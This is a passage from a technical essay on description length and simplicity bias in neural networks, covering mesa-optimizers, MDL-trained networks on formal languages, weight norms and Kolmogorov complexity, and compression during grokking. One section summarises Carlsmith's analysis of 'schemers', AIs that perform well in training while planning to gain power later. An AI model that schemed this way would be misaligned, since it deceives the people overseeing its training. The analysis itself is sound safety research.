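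These results assume a learner that always finds the shortest description, however long the search takes. They don't cover networks that use the same weights repeatedly, such as looped networks. But they show that "short" means something quite different for programs than for circuits, even when both describe the same function.

### Search procedures and lists of heuristics

People often use description length informally to predict what training will produce. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues ask when a trained network will itself search through possible actions and choose the one that does best by some objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. A network could instead rely on a large collection of heuristics, which are rules for what to do in particular situations.

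According to one argument about compression, training can favour networks that search for good actions. Some tasks require very complicated behaviour, and training tends to favour less complex algorithms. A search procedure is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour because the network needs to store only how to look for good actions, not the actions themselves. For example, chess and Go have vast numbers of positions, but the same strategy of searching through possible moves works for all of them.

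The paper illustrates this with a single maze. If the maze is long enough, a list of all the turns is longer than a general procedure for solving mazes. Training on this one maze might therefore produce a network that can solve every maze. Suppose the route passes 5,000 junctions with two ways forward at each. The list of turns takes 5,000 bits, while a program that searches any maze can be written in about 150 characters of Python, or 1,200 bits.

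This comparison relies on loops, which let the Python program repeat the same few instructions thousands of times. A feed-forward network that advances one junction at a time would need at least 5,000 copies of the search step, one after another. Even at just ten gates per copy, the network would need 50,000 gates, and listing them would take far more than 5,000 bits. By that measure, the list of turns is simpler. So the argument works only if training favours short descriptions in a language where repetition adds almost nothing to the length.

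Hubinger and colleagues anticipate much of this. They expect a penalty on description length to favour search and a penalty on running time to favour heuristics, since heuristics are in effect answers that training has worked out in advance. They conjecture that neither the smallest circuit for a problem nor the one with the fewest layers is ever a mesa-optimizer. They also say that networks with a memory are more likely to learn to search. When today's language models write out their reasoning, they reuse the same weights for every token, which restores a kind of loop. This makes the argument stronger for them than for a network that answers in one pass.

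The paper has another argument for search that doesn't depend on description length. Suppose that training can do a total amount of work P, and that the network will face N situations that each need a different response. Training can prepare responses directly, but then it has to divide its work among all N. Or it can spend an amount f(x) on building a search that does an amount of work x in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then receives

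(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The unit here is also the bit, but it measures how many times the work halves the remaining options, not the length of a description. Say that P is 10,000 and that each unit of search takes 100 units to build. With 10 situations, preparing responses gives each situation 1,000 units, while putting everything into search gives each 100. With 1,000 situations, preparation gives each 10 units and search still gives 100. Search gives more whenever there are more than 100 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it explains why they expect search in varied environments even if nobody can say which language training favours.

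Evidence from arithmetic supports both sides. The small networks that add modulo 113 replaced their stored answers with a compact procedure. The large language models that Nikankin and colleagues examined use thousands of neurons that follow many different rules, although the school method has a much shorter description. Neither case involves a search, but the language models show that training doesn't always find a compact solution that exists.

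### What training can reach

Training improves a network in small steps, so it cannot reach a short solution if there is no gradual path to it. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A search procedure, for example, may not help at all until a large part of it is in place.

A variant of the parity problem shows that a rule with a short description can be hard for a network to learn. Someone secretly chooses some of 40 input bits, and the right answer is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1. Writing down the choice takes only 40 bits. In the debate about Solomonoff induction, Kaarel points out that finding the chosen bits is a simple problem in linear algebra. Each example gives one equation, and a few more than 40 examples are usually enough to find the solution. But a network has difficulty learning the answer from examples, because a guess that is wrong about even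 one of the 40 bits agrees with the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, just like a guess that is wrong about 20. A training algorithm that looks for small improvements therefore gets no sign that it is close.

Dmitry concludes that training doesn't arrive at the solution that the largest share of weight settings produce. In his view, it makes the most efficient change to the existing solution, so a plausible series of steps must lead from the random starting weights to the final mechanism. He thinks the resulting solutions are often more modular than the shortest one, with more separate parts. If he is right, training could favour solutions with many small parts that the network can learn one at a time, even when these take more bits to describe.

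Lucius accepts that his account leaves this out and calls it a simplified first approximation. But he doesn't think small steps confine a learner to nearby ideas in the long run. A person who can't improve a car design directly can first work on an easier problem, such as designing a car with wheels that turn by themselves, and then return to the original one. A system that has learned to choose its own intermediate problems could in time reach solutions that no direct series of improvements leads to. Dmitry similarly allows that a network that had already learned something about logic could solve parity by a roundabout route, though not by finding the most compact solution directly. So what training can reach depends on what the network has already learned, which no measure of the final solution alone can reflect.

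### Simplicity and the goals of an AI

Carlsmith examines a more controversial prediction, that training will produce "schemers", AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Many different long-term goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that performs well for other reasons needs a more specific goal. A schemer's goal could therefore be simpler, which is a reason to expect schemers if training favours simplicity.

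The strength of this reason depends on the kind of simplicity. If simplicity means the length of the algorithm rewritten in a language such as Python, all the difficulties about languages and loops apply. Carlsmith adds that using this measure usually assumes we can describe the algorithm more abstractly than by copying out the network, and he wonders how well the arguments would hold up without that assumption. It's also unclear why training would favor algorithms that are short when written in Python. He suggests it might do so indirectly, to the extent that those algorithms also use few weights.

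He finds the case for parameter simplicity, the number of weights an algorithm uses, more convincing. A network that needs fewer weights for one job has more left for others, so it will probably perform better overall. Training should therefore favor such solutions, but only if weights are scarce. They may well be scarce in a language model that has to learn from trillions of words, but they weren't in the small network that adds modulo 113, which had ample room for its full table and still switched to the procedure. The argument also requires a way to tell which weights belong to which algorithm, which is hard when different tasks share the same neurons.

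People who call schemers' goals simple may also mean that the whole set of such goals is simple, rather than any one of them. A set can be much simpler than its members. The set of all 1,000-bit strings takes only a few words to describe, but almost every string in it takes about 1,000 bits. If a great many goals would make an AI scheme, training may be likely to produce one of them, even if each is complicated. Carlsmith thinks this argument is about how many such goals there are, and that calling it a simplicity argument only causes confusion.

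He also doubts that a simpler goal would save many bits. An AI advanced enough to scheme already has to represent concepts such as honesty, reward and human values, whatever its own goal is. A simpler goal therefore saves bits only on the link between the goal and a concept the network already has. As a rough estimate, if the network has a million concepts, picking out any one of them takes about 20 bits, so a schemer could save at most about 20 bits by having a goal that needs no picking out.

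The effect of a 20-bit difference in description length between two goals depends on how training responds to simplicity. If training worked like a random choice among all settings of the weights, the simpler goal would be about a million times as likely. If simplicity matters only because it frees weights for other uses, the difference would have almost no effect, because 20 bits is less than a single 32-bit weight.

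Training might not produce a schemer even if goals that lead to scheming vastly outnumber those that don't. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ goals that lead to scheming for each one that doesn't. If every training step can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to offset this, and as he understands it, a very large model may go through more than a million. Training would rule out the goals that lead to scheming only if schemers performed worse. Carlsmith thinks they might, because a schemer has to spend some of its reasoning on its long-term plans and on looking for opportunities to act on them. He guesses that this extra reasoning uses substantially more resources than a simpler goal saves.

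## Putting a price in bits on weights during training

Carlsmith's arguments depend on how strongly training favours simple solutions. Ordinary training minimises only the bits for the data given the model, so any preference for short descriptions has to arise indirectly. Researchers can make the preference explicit by adding a second term, so that training minimises

training loss + λ × complexity of the network,

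where λ is a number that sets how much complexity counts against errors. The usual choices for the second term are weight norms. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares, so a weight of −3 adds 3 to the first and 9 to the second. In plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty amounts to weight decay.

An MDL objective penalizes a network by the number of bits needed to describe it. The error is also measured in bits, so we can add the two terms directly, with the penalty's multiplier λ equal to 1. L1 and L2 penalties depend on the size of the weights, and there is no comparable rule for converting size into bits of error, so researchers usually choose λ for them by trial and error.

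Lan and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of penalising weights by the bits needed to encode them back at least to Hinton and van Camp, who in 1993 minimised the combined encoded length of a network's weights and errors but kept its architecture fixed. In the same year, Zhang and Mühlenbein used a genetic algorithm to search for architectures with a low minimum description length (MDL) score. In 1994, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave an MDL argument for "flat minima", regions where the weights can change without much effect on the error. In 1997, Schmidhuber searched for networks using a measure close to MDL that also takes running time into account.

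### A code for a small network

To count the bits, we need a code that a receiver could turn back into the network. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) defines one for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and can carry values from one step to the next.

The code begins with whole numbers. A number in binary doesn't show where it ends, so the code first gives its length as a row of 1s, then a 0, then the digits. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. A number with d binary digits takes 2d + 1 bits. (This follows the worked example in the 2024 paper. The 2021 paper's version is a bit shorter for some numbers.)

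A weight is a signed fraction, encoded as one bit for the sign plus the codes for the numerator and the denominator. The code for a connection contains the number of the unit it leads to, its weight, and one bit for whether it acts at once or at the next step. Each unit also applies an activation function to the sum of its inputs, and each function adds a fixed number of bits: 0 for passing the sum on unchanged, 2 for squaring it, 4 for turning negative sums into zero, and 8 for a step function that outputs only 0 or 1.

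The 2021 paper's example network has two input units and one output unit. The output unit adds half the current value of input 1, twice the previous value of input 2, and a constant (a bias) of 1. It then applies a sigmoid function, which squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 and takes 4 bits to encode. We can calculate the network's description length as follows, with one extra bit per unit to show whether it has a bias.

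| What the code specifies | Bits |
|---|---|
| The network has 3 units | 5 |
| Unit 1 has one outgoing connection | 3 |
| It leads to unit 3, has a weight of +1/2 and acts at once | 15 |
| Unit 2 has one outgoing connection | 3 |
| It leads to unit 3, has a weight of +2/1 and acts at the next step | 15 |
| Unit 3 uses a sigmoid | 4 |
| Unit 3 has no outgoing connections | 3 |
| Unit 3 has a bias of +1/1 | 7 |
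| Which units have a bias | 3 |
| **Total** | **58** |

The total depends partly on the prices of the activation functions, which the researchers chose.

### Small weights with long descriptions

This code can rank weights differently from L1 and L2. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compare the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The second is smaller, so it gets a smaller penalty under both L1 and L2. But written as fractions, 0.1 is 1/10, which takes 13 bits, and 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which takes 57.

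Abudy and colleagues point out that a network could, in principle, store an entire training corpus in a single weight. For example, the 1,000 random answers from the first section come to 7,000 bits, and writing those bits after a binary point gives one number between 0 and 1. A recurrent network can read the bits back by doubling the number at every step. If the result is at least 1, the next bit is 1, and the network subtracts 1 before continuing. Otherwise, the next bit is 0.

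This weight adds less than 1 to either norm, so it counts as simpler than a plain weight of 2 under L1 and L2. In the fraction code it takes about 28,000 bits, because the numerator and denominator each have about 7,000 digits and each digit takes two bits. Sending the answers in full takes only a quarter as many bits, so minimizing the MDL objective would never lead to this trick.

An ordinary 32-bit weight can't store 7,000 digits, and Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would most probably never find such a weight. They are more concerned about milder cases, where a network may adjust its weights to several decimal places to fit chance features of the training sample. A penalty on the size of the weights does little to discourage this.

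### Networks that evolve under an MDL score

The researchers tested these objectives on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In the simplest, aⁿbⁿ, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. The string so far doesn't determine when the a's will stop, but once the first b appears, the rest is certain. A procedure that counts works for strings of any length, while a lookup table works only for the lengths it contains.

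In the 2021 study, Lan and colleagues searched for networks with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random networks that have no hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs). It then repeatedly draws two networks, compares their MDL scores, and replaces the worse one with a slightly altered copy of the better one. An alteration can add or remove a unit or connection, replace an activation function, or change the numerator or denominator of a weight. A run lasted 25,000 generations and had 125,000 networks, split into 250 groups that occasionally exchanged members.

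For comparison, the researchers trained standard recurrent networks by gradient descent in 84 configurations that varied in design, size and penalty. The table gives the test accuracy of the best network of each kind. For most tasks, accuracy is the share of fully predictable symbols the network got right, but for the bracket tasks it is the share of steps at which the network gave every forbidden symbol a probability below 0.5%.

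| Task | Training strings | MDL network | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 500 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 500 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 500 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| aⁿb²ⁿ (twice as many b's) | 500 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ (as many c's as a's and b's together) | 500 | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Matching brackets, one kind | 500 | 100.0% | 10.8% |
| Matching brackets, two kinds | 20,000 | 99.3% | 89.0% |
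| Addition | 400 | 100.0% | 79.4% |

The networks often differ only slightly in accuracy, but they differ more in the probabilities they assign. On aⁿbⁿ, the MDL network needed 0.258 bits per symbol, the theoretical minimum, and the best standard network needed 0.51. The MDL networks were also small enough for the researchers to understand completely. For six of the eight tasks, the researchers proved that a network they had found is correct on every possible string.

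With only 100 training strings, the MDL networks did worse than the standard ones on two tasks. On aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, for example, their accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 99.8% for the standard networks. An objective that penalizes every unit may favor a network that is too simple when there are too few examples to offset the added penalty of a better one.

The 2021 comparison also changed more than the objective. The MDL networks came from a different search algorithm, which could vary their architecture and activation functions. Any of these differences could have helped, so the result doesn't show that the objective caused the improvement.

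### Is the correct network an optimum?

In 2024, Lan and colleagues fixed the architecture so that they could study the effect of the objective alone. They used an LSTM, a common recurrent network with a built-in memory, and set its weights by hand so that it recognises aⁿbⁿ perfectly. In this "golden network", as they call it, one memory value goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b. If a network with similar weights scores better under some objective, then training with that objective would lead away from the correct solution even after reaching it.

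They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one had learned to count, but imperfectly. The longest training string had 21 a's, and the network was correct up to 72 a's. At 73, its count had drifted so far that it accepted strings with one b too few. Over all lengths up to 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

The researchers then calculated each objective around each network. The table gives the lowest training score they found in each neighbourhood, with λ set to 0.1 for the two norms.

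| Objective | Around the golden network | Around the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Training loss + L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Training loss + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The golden network scores badly under L1 and L2 because exact counting needs large weights. An LSTM controls its memory through gates that are never fully open or shut, and even a slight leak makes the count inaccurate. Lan and colleagues therefore used weights of 127, which nearly eliminate the leak. Each of these weights adds 16,129 to the L2 penalty but takes only 19 bits to encode as a fraction.

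A smaller λ would not make the golden network optimal. One LSTM trained without any penalty or early stopping reached a training loss of 0.357, slightly lower than the golden network's, with far smaller weights. Its sum of loss and penalty is therefore lower than the golden network's at every value of λ, even though its test accuracy was only about 65%.

Under MDL, the golden network scored best in its neighbourhood, but that neighbourhood was a two-dimensional slice, along random directions, of a space with about a hundred dimensions. Lan and colleagues accept that a faulty network with a better MDL score may exist elsewhere, and that L1 or L2 may have a perfect optimum they did not find.

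### Six languages and three ways of searching

Abudy and colleagues extended the test to six languages. Besides aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and the two bracket languages, they used nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". They had a golden network for each language, some from earlier genetic searches and some built by hand, and used these networks as starting points in three experiments.

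In the first, a genetic algorithm could change both architecture and weights. The initial population was random except for one copy of the golden network. Four versions of the search minimised the training loss, either alone or with the MDL term, an L1 penalty or an L2 penalty added. In the version without a penalty, networks could not exceed three times the golden network's description length, because they would otherwise have kept growing.

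The researchers then measured how many more bits the winning network needed for the test strings than the theoretical minimum, which is 2.94 bits per string for aⁿbⁿ.

| Task | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Brackets, two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
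| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| English fragment | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

Small negative values are possible because the test strings don't represent the language exactly. On the training strings, the ranking was nearly reversed. The networks trained without MDL fitted those strings better than the true probabilities do, which means they had learned chance patterns in the sample.

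In the second experiment, every network started as a copy of the golden network, and only the weights and biases could change. The networks ended within 0.2% of the minimum on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ under all four objectives. On the English fragment, they exceeded it by 0.8% with MDL, 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with L2. So MDL's advantage doesn't come only from its influence on the architecture.

The third experiment used gradient descent from the golden weights. It left out MDL, which gradient descent can't minimise, and covered only the three languages whose golden networks could use smooth activation functions. All the networks moved away from the correct solution, though usually not far. With one kind of bracket, for example, the excess rose from 0.8% to 1.0% with no penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. Abudy and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, λ = 1, and a weaker penalty would probably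 have done less harm.

The description of the weights grew much more than the errors. For aⁿbⁿ it went from 274 bits to more than 5,500, because gradient descent had turned short fractions into long decimals. This increase overstates the change in what the networks do, because the code uses bits for every digit of a weight, including digits that could change without affecting any answer.

MDL also did not always keep the perfect network, because with little data a slightly wrong network can give the shortest total description. For two kinds of bracket, the golden network takes 579 bits and the training strings another 2,122. The search replaced it with a network that takes only 327 bits. The new network needs about 9 more bits than the golden network to encode the training strings, and it is 2% worse than the minimum on the test strings. If those extra bits grew in proportion to the data,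 it would take about 14,000 training strings instead of 500 for the golden network to have the lower total. On the English fragment, the MDL network gave zero probability to a symbol that does occur. Such an error makes the score infinite, so the researchers replaced zeros with a tiny probability.

The choice of language also helped, because the search could use any activation function in the task's golden network. For the task with two kinds of bracket, these functions include the remainder after division by 3, which the search would otherwise have had to build from several units.

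### The shortest network that fits the data

These experiments can't show how the shortest network would behave on larger problems. Chatterjee and Sudijono address that question with a theorem about feed-forward networks. The description of such a network can become very long when a calculation repeats, so their code can describe a group of layers once and then specify how many times it occurs.

The data in their theorem come from a program in a small language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and loops. The proof first turns the program into a network. Every variable becomes a neuron, and each statement becomes one or two layers. A loop becomes many identical copies of the layers inside it, together with a counter that switches off the copies the program doesn't need. If the program has L statements and V variables, and no value ever exceeds B, the network's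 description length is at most

c × L³ × V² × log B,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the program.

The rest of the proof is a counting argument. Only a limited number of networks have descriptions this short. They include the network made from the program and the shortest network that fits all the training examples, which can't be longer than the program's network. Suppose two networks on this list give different answers on at least 1% of inputs. The chance that they agree on 4,000 random examples is at most 0.99⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the list has a million networks, there are about 500 billion pairs, so the chance that any such pair agrees on all the examples is less than two in a million. The shortest network and the program's network agree on all the examples, so they almost certainly agree on at least 99% of new inputs too.

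In general, the shortest network has an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of examples is

n = (c × L³ × V² × ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

with a different constant c. Neither the learner nor the network needs any hint about the program. If someone has corrupted a fraction of the training answers, Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that the error rate stays roughly in proportion to that fraction.

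The main example is a test for prime numbers. The program multiplies all pairs of numbers from 2 to x and checks whether any product equals x. For numbers up to N, the shortest network's average error is at most a constant times (ln N)/n. About one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always outputs "not prime" has an error rate of about 1/ln N. The shortest network must have a lower error rate than this once n is much larger than (ln N)².

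The bound contains a large constant as well as (ln N)², which is about 190 when N is a million. The program has 11 statements and 9 variables, so L³V² is about 108,000, and the program's values can reach N². Even if the remaining constant were 1, we would need about 41 million examples to guarantee an improvement on "not prime", and there are only a million numbers. When N is a trillion, the same calculation gives about 165 million examples, a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that a more careful proof would reduce the dependence on L and V.

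A short description also doesn't guarantee a small network. The program for primes has three nested loops, including the one that multiplies, and the construction copies the contents of each loop N² + 1 times. For numbers up to 1,000, this produces about 10¹⁸ copies of the innermost layers. The network with the shortest description may be smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would be small enough to build.

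### When a weight norm does measure program length

The experiments with formal languages suggest that weight norms are poor substitutes for description length. Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that under certain conditions they are very good ones. His networks are looped transformers, which apply the same layers again and again until they decide to stop, and can use more and more working space as they do so. They also have constant precision, which means that each weight must come from a fixed, finite set of values. Among all such networks that compute a function f, the smallest norm approaches

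δᵖ × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. Here δ is the smallest nonzero size a weight can have, and p is 1 for the L1 norm and 2 for the sum of squares.

At constant precision, both norms are within a constant factor of the number of nonzero weights. If the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1, each nonzero weight adds exactly 1 to both norms. With more values, each nonzero weight adds an amount between a fixed minimum and maximum. The remaining question is how many nonzero weights a network needs to compute f.

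One half of the proof turns a network into a program. A network with W nonzero weights needs at most 2W neurons, because each weight connects two and we can delete any unconnected neurons. We list the connections neuron by neuron. For each weight, we record the neuron at the other end, which takes about log₂ W bits, and the weight's value, which takes a few more. A fixed piece of code reads the list and runs the network. The whole program is about W × log₂ W bits long, and K(f) can't be greater than that, so W must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

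The other half turns a program into a network. An earlier version of Musat's paper used one weight for each bit of the program. This left a gap between the two halves, because the network then has about K(f) weights rather than K(f)/log₂ K(f). The later version closes the gap by storing information in the positions of the weights. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a single nonzero weight can be in a million places, so its position carries about 20 bits even if its value carries none.

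Musat writes the shortest program for f into a large matrix in this way, giving every stored weight the smallest size, δ. A small circuit reads the entries in order, using one pointer for the row and one for the column. The circuit's size grows with the matrix's side length rather than its area, so for long programs it adds little to the norm. The network then copies the program into its working space, where more layers run it by simulating a universal machine. These layers are the same size for every program.

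Musat's conclusion about training also requires a suitable λ. Minimising the loss plus λ times the norm gives nearly optimal compression for very complex tasks if λ is close to the logarithm of the total description length, divided by δᵖ. This is reasonable, because describing a nonzero weight takes about as many bits as that logarithm.

### How the theorem fits with the experiments

Musat agrees with Abudy and colleagues that if a weight can be any fraction, even a tiny one can hold any amount of information, such as a whole corpus. Musat's theorem applies only where this is impossible. It therefore doesn't cover the genetic searches, which used fractions with no fixed limit on their digits, or Chatterjee and Sudijono's networks, whose weights get larger as the numbers in the program do.

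The two results also concern different optima. Musat compares the best networks of any size, anywhere in weight space. The experiments start from one correct network and test whether a nearby network scores better on the objective. A correct network can be far from the one with the smallest norm, as the LSTM with weights of 127 is. The experiments are closer to what training does, and Musat notes that his theorem does not cover training.

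Looping also matters. The recurrent networks in the experiments reuse their weights too, but they take one step for each symbol and must give their output immediately. Musat's networks can compute for any number of steps, which allows a fixed group of layers to run any program.

The theorem describes a limit, and the networks in these experiments are far from it. The golden networks of 2025 take between 113 and 967 bits. At that size, the layers that imitate a universal machine would account for nearly the whole norm. Even for a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's proof would contain about 375,000 nonzero weights. The two numbers come within a factor of two of each other only for programs of more than about ten trillion bits. A better construction might bring them that close for shorter programs.

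The limit is even further away with the number formats people use. These formats have constant precision, as Musat emphasises, but a common 16-bit format can represent numbers as small as 6 × 10⁻⁸. A single weight of 1 therefore adds as much to the sum of squares as 280 trillion weights of that size. The stored program would have to be enormous to noticeably affect the norm, so for networks of ordinary size, the theorem gives us little reason to read a weight norm as a number of bits.

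It also doesn't show that random weights favour short programs. The earlier version of the paper claimed that a preference for small weights gives outputs nearly the same probabilities as Solomonoff induction does. In the later version, Musat instead proves a partial negative result. If we draw the weights independently at random, then as the networks get wider, either almost none have a small norm or almost none ever produce output. He leaves open whether other ways of drawing the weights would do better.

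For networks without loops, the natural counterpart of a program is a circuit. According to Musat, Jacot's *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025) bounds a weighted L1 norm from above and below in terms of the number of gates in a binary circuit. The result allows real-valued weights and applies to residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. A small norm in this setting therefore corresponds to few gates, which is closer to a count of parts than to the length of a program with loops.

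### Searching for networks with short descriptions

An objective is useful only if an algorithm can find networks that score well on it. Gradient descent relies on how the score changes when a weight moves slightly, but under the fraction code these changes give no useful guidance. A weight of 1/2 takes 9 bits and a weight of 0.4999 takes 57, and the number of bits for values in between rises and falls without any pattern. Lan and colleagues plotted the MDL score around their golden network and found a jagged surface, whereas L1 and L2 give smooth ones.

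This is why the experiments relied on genetic algorithms, which need only the score itself but have to test far more networks. With 125,000 networks and 25,000 generations, a run of the 2021 search tested about 3 billion altered copies. In the 2025 study, each genetic search used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient descent experiments finished on a personal computer in under an hour. The networks in these searches were so small that a complete description of one is shorter than a paragraph of text. A language model has billions of weights, and testing a single altered copy would mean running it on a large sample of text.

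The search may miss a good solution even on small tasks. An earlier attempt to evolve a network for two kinds of bracket didn't reach a perfect one, which Abudy and colleagues attribute to the limits of the search. Partly for this reason, they started their own searches from golden networks, so their results show which solutions are kept under each objective, not which ones a search from scratch would find. As of 2025, they knew of no test of their method on transformers, and they named the lack of a smooth objective as its main limitation.

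One option is to replace the bit count with a smooth approximation, as Shaw and colleagues do for transformers. They define a class of objectives whose best solution compresses any data set to within a fixed number of bits of what the shortest program achieves, provided the transformer can be as large as necessary. They prove that such objectives exist and construct one that gradient descent can use. It gives each weight a code length based on a mixture of bell curves whose positions and widths also adapt during training. Weights near the centre of a narrow curve take few bits to encode, so a network can save bits by using a few values many times, and the code length changes gradually as a weight moves.

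On a small algorithmic task, this objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well. But standard training algorithms failed to find it when Shaw and colleagues started from random weights.

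## Compressing trained weights, and whether falling complexity explains grokking

We can train a network in the ordinary way and then see how small a file it fits into, instead of searching for a network with a short description. If a fixed program can rebuild the network from the file, the combined length of the file and the program is an upper limit on the network's Kolmogorov complexity. DeMoss and colleagues used this idea to track networks during grokking, and found that complexity rises while a network memorises and falls as it generalises. They suggest that this change is the central mechanism behind grokking. Several other experiments bear on whether the fall causes generalisation or results from it.

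### From weights to a small file

A general-purpose compression program such as bzip2 saves space by finding repeated patterns. It doesn't shrink a trained network much, because the weights are full of random digits left over from the starting values and from the training process. No general method can tell which digits are random, so DeMoss and colleagues use the training loss to judge which details matter. Their algorithm repeats these steps many times:

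1. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and a step size Δ.
2. Reduce the rank of each weight matrix. A matrix is a sum of directions of different strengths, and the algorithm keeps the strongest ones until they make up at least a share τ of the total strength.
3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. Measure the loss of the altered network. Reject the result if the loss has moved by ε or more.
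5. Otherwise, compress the result with bzip2, and keep the file if it is the smallest so far.

An optimiser uses the results of earlier rounds to choose the next τ and Δ.

A matrix with 128 rows and 512 columns has 65,536 weights. Each direction takes about 640 numbers to write down, so ten directions take about a tenth of the space. With more than 102 directions, this form would be longer than the matrix itself, so the algorithm leaves the matrix as it is. Rounding helps by making values repeat. With a step size of 0.1, the weights 0.4372 and 0.3816 both become 0.4.

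The main experiments use a generous tolerance of ε = 1. Guessing blindly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, and a network with a loss of 1 typically gives the right answer a probability of only about 37%. DeMoss and colleagues point out that minimum description length gives a principled way to choose ε. A looser tolerance shortens the file but lengthens the corrections that a receiver needs to recover the training answers, and the best ε minimises their total length. For 2,554 training answers, an extra loss of 1 adds about 3,700 bits of corrections, so the looser tolerance is worthwhile only if it shrinks the file by more than that.

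### Which network the file describes

The file contains enough information to rebuild the coarse-grained network, the one left after rank reduction and rounding. It doesn't contain the discarded digits, which would take up most of the space. Its size is therefore an upper bound on the complexity of the coarse-grained network, but not on that of the original. DeMoss and colleagues take the method from a study of two mixing liquids by Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, who called the compressed size of a blurred description "apparent complexity".

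This is reasonable to measure if we care about the effective program, since random digits aren't part of it. But the acceptance test checks only the training loss, so the coarse-grained network may answer held-out questions differently from the original, particularly with a loose tolerance such as 1.

The file can also be much longer than necessary, because bzip2 can't detect that 113 numbers in an embedding follow a cosine wave. A network could therefore become simpler without the file getting shorter.

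### The rise and fall of complexity

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. They used one-layer networks trained on 20% of the input pairs for addition and multiplication, and two-layer networks trained on 30% for subtraction and division. Some networks were trained without regularisation (pressure to stay simple), some with weight decay, and some with weight decay and two additions the researchers devised.

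One addition is a penalty related to effective rank, a smooth count of the directions that a matrix uses appreciably. To calculate it, we divide the strength of each direction by the total strength, take the entropy of the shares, and raise e to that power. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% of the strength and the other 10%, it is about 1.38.

The other addition is random noise in the weights during training. DeMoss and colleagues explain its purpose with a simple formula for the information that one positive weight can hold:

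bits = log₂ (largest possible value / smallest distinguishable step).

A weight between 0 and 1 with steps of 0.01 can hold about 6.6 bits. Halving the range or doubling the step size saves one bit. Weight decay limits the range, but even a small weight can store information in its fine digits. Noise makes those digits unusable.

Without regularisation, the networks' complexity rose as they memorised the training data and stayed high, and they never generalised. In the regularised networks, complexity peaked around memorisation and fell as they generalised. The same rise and fall appeared at several values of ε. The networks with both additions ended up with the smallest files and the lowest effective ranks.

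The rise and fall in complexity is easy to miss with a weaker compression method. The full algorithm compresses the networks 30 to 40 times better than bzip2 alone. The bzip2 curve is almost flat, with a slight dip around step 1,000, when the regularised networks generalised. Rounding without rank reduction gives files about twice as large as the full algorithm's, and it doesn't show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction when weight decay is the only regularisation. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, likewise found that the compressed size of image classifiers' raw weights had no meaningful relation to how well the classifiers had learned. A flat curve from an ordinary compression program is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed inside a network.

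DeMoss and colleagues also put their file sizes into the first section's bound on the error rate. In every case the bound was vacuous, meaning that it guaranteed nothing, which they attribute to the small data sets and the large number of weights. By our calculation, with 2,554 training pairs the bound drops below 1 only for descriptions shorter than about 5,080 bits, or 635 bytes, and the one-layer network has more than 200,000 weights. Even for the 1,370-bit Python version of the trigonometric procedure, the bound would guarantee only an error rate of at most about 52%. The bound therefore can't explain why these networks generalise so well, even though their complexity and test accuracy change together.

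### Guarantees for language models

The same kind of bound becomes useful with much more data. A million-bit description adds about 14 to the bound with 2,554 examples, but only about 0.22 with ten million.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. Their method, SubLoRA, makes a network compressible from the start of training. It builds on LoRA, which writes the change in a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA calculates the entries of those thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers, w:

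weights = starting weights + LoRA(P × w),

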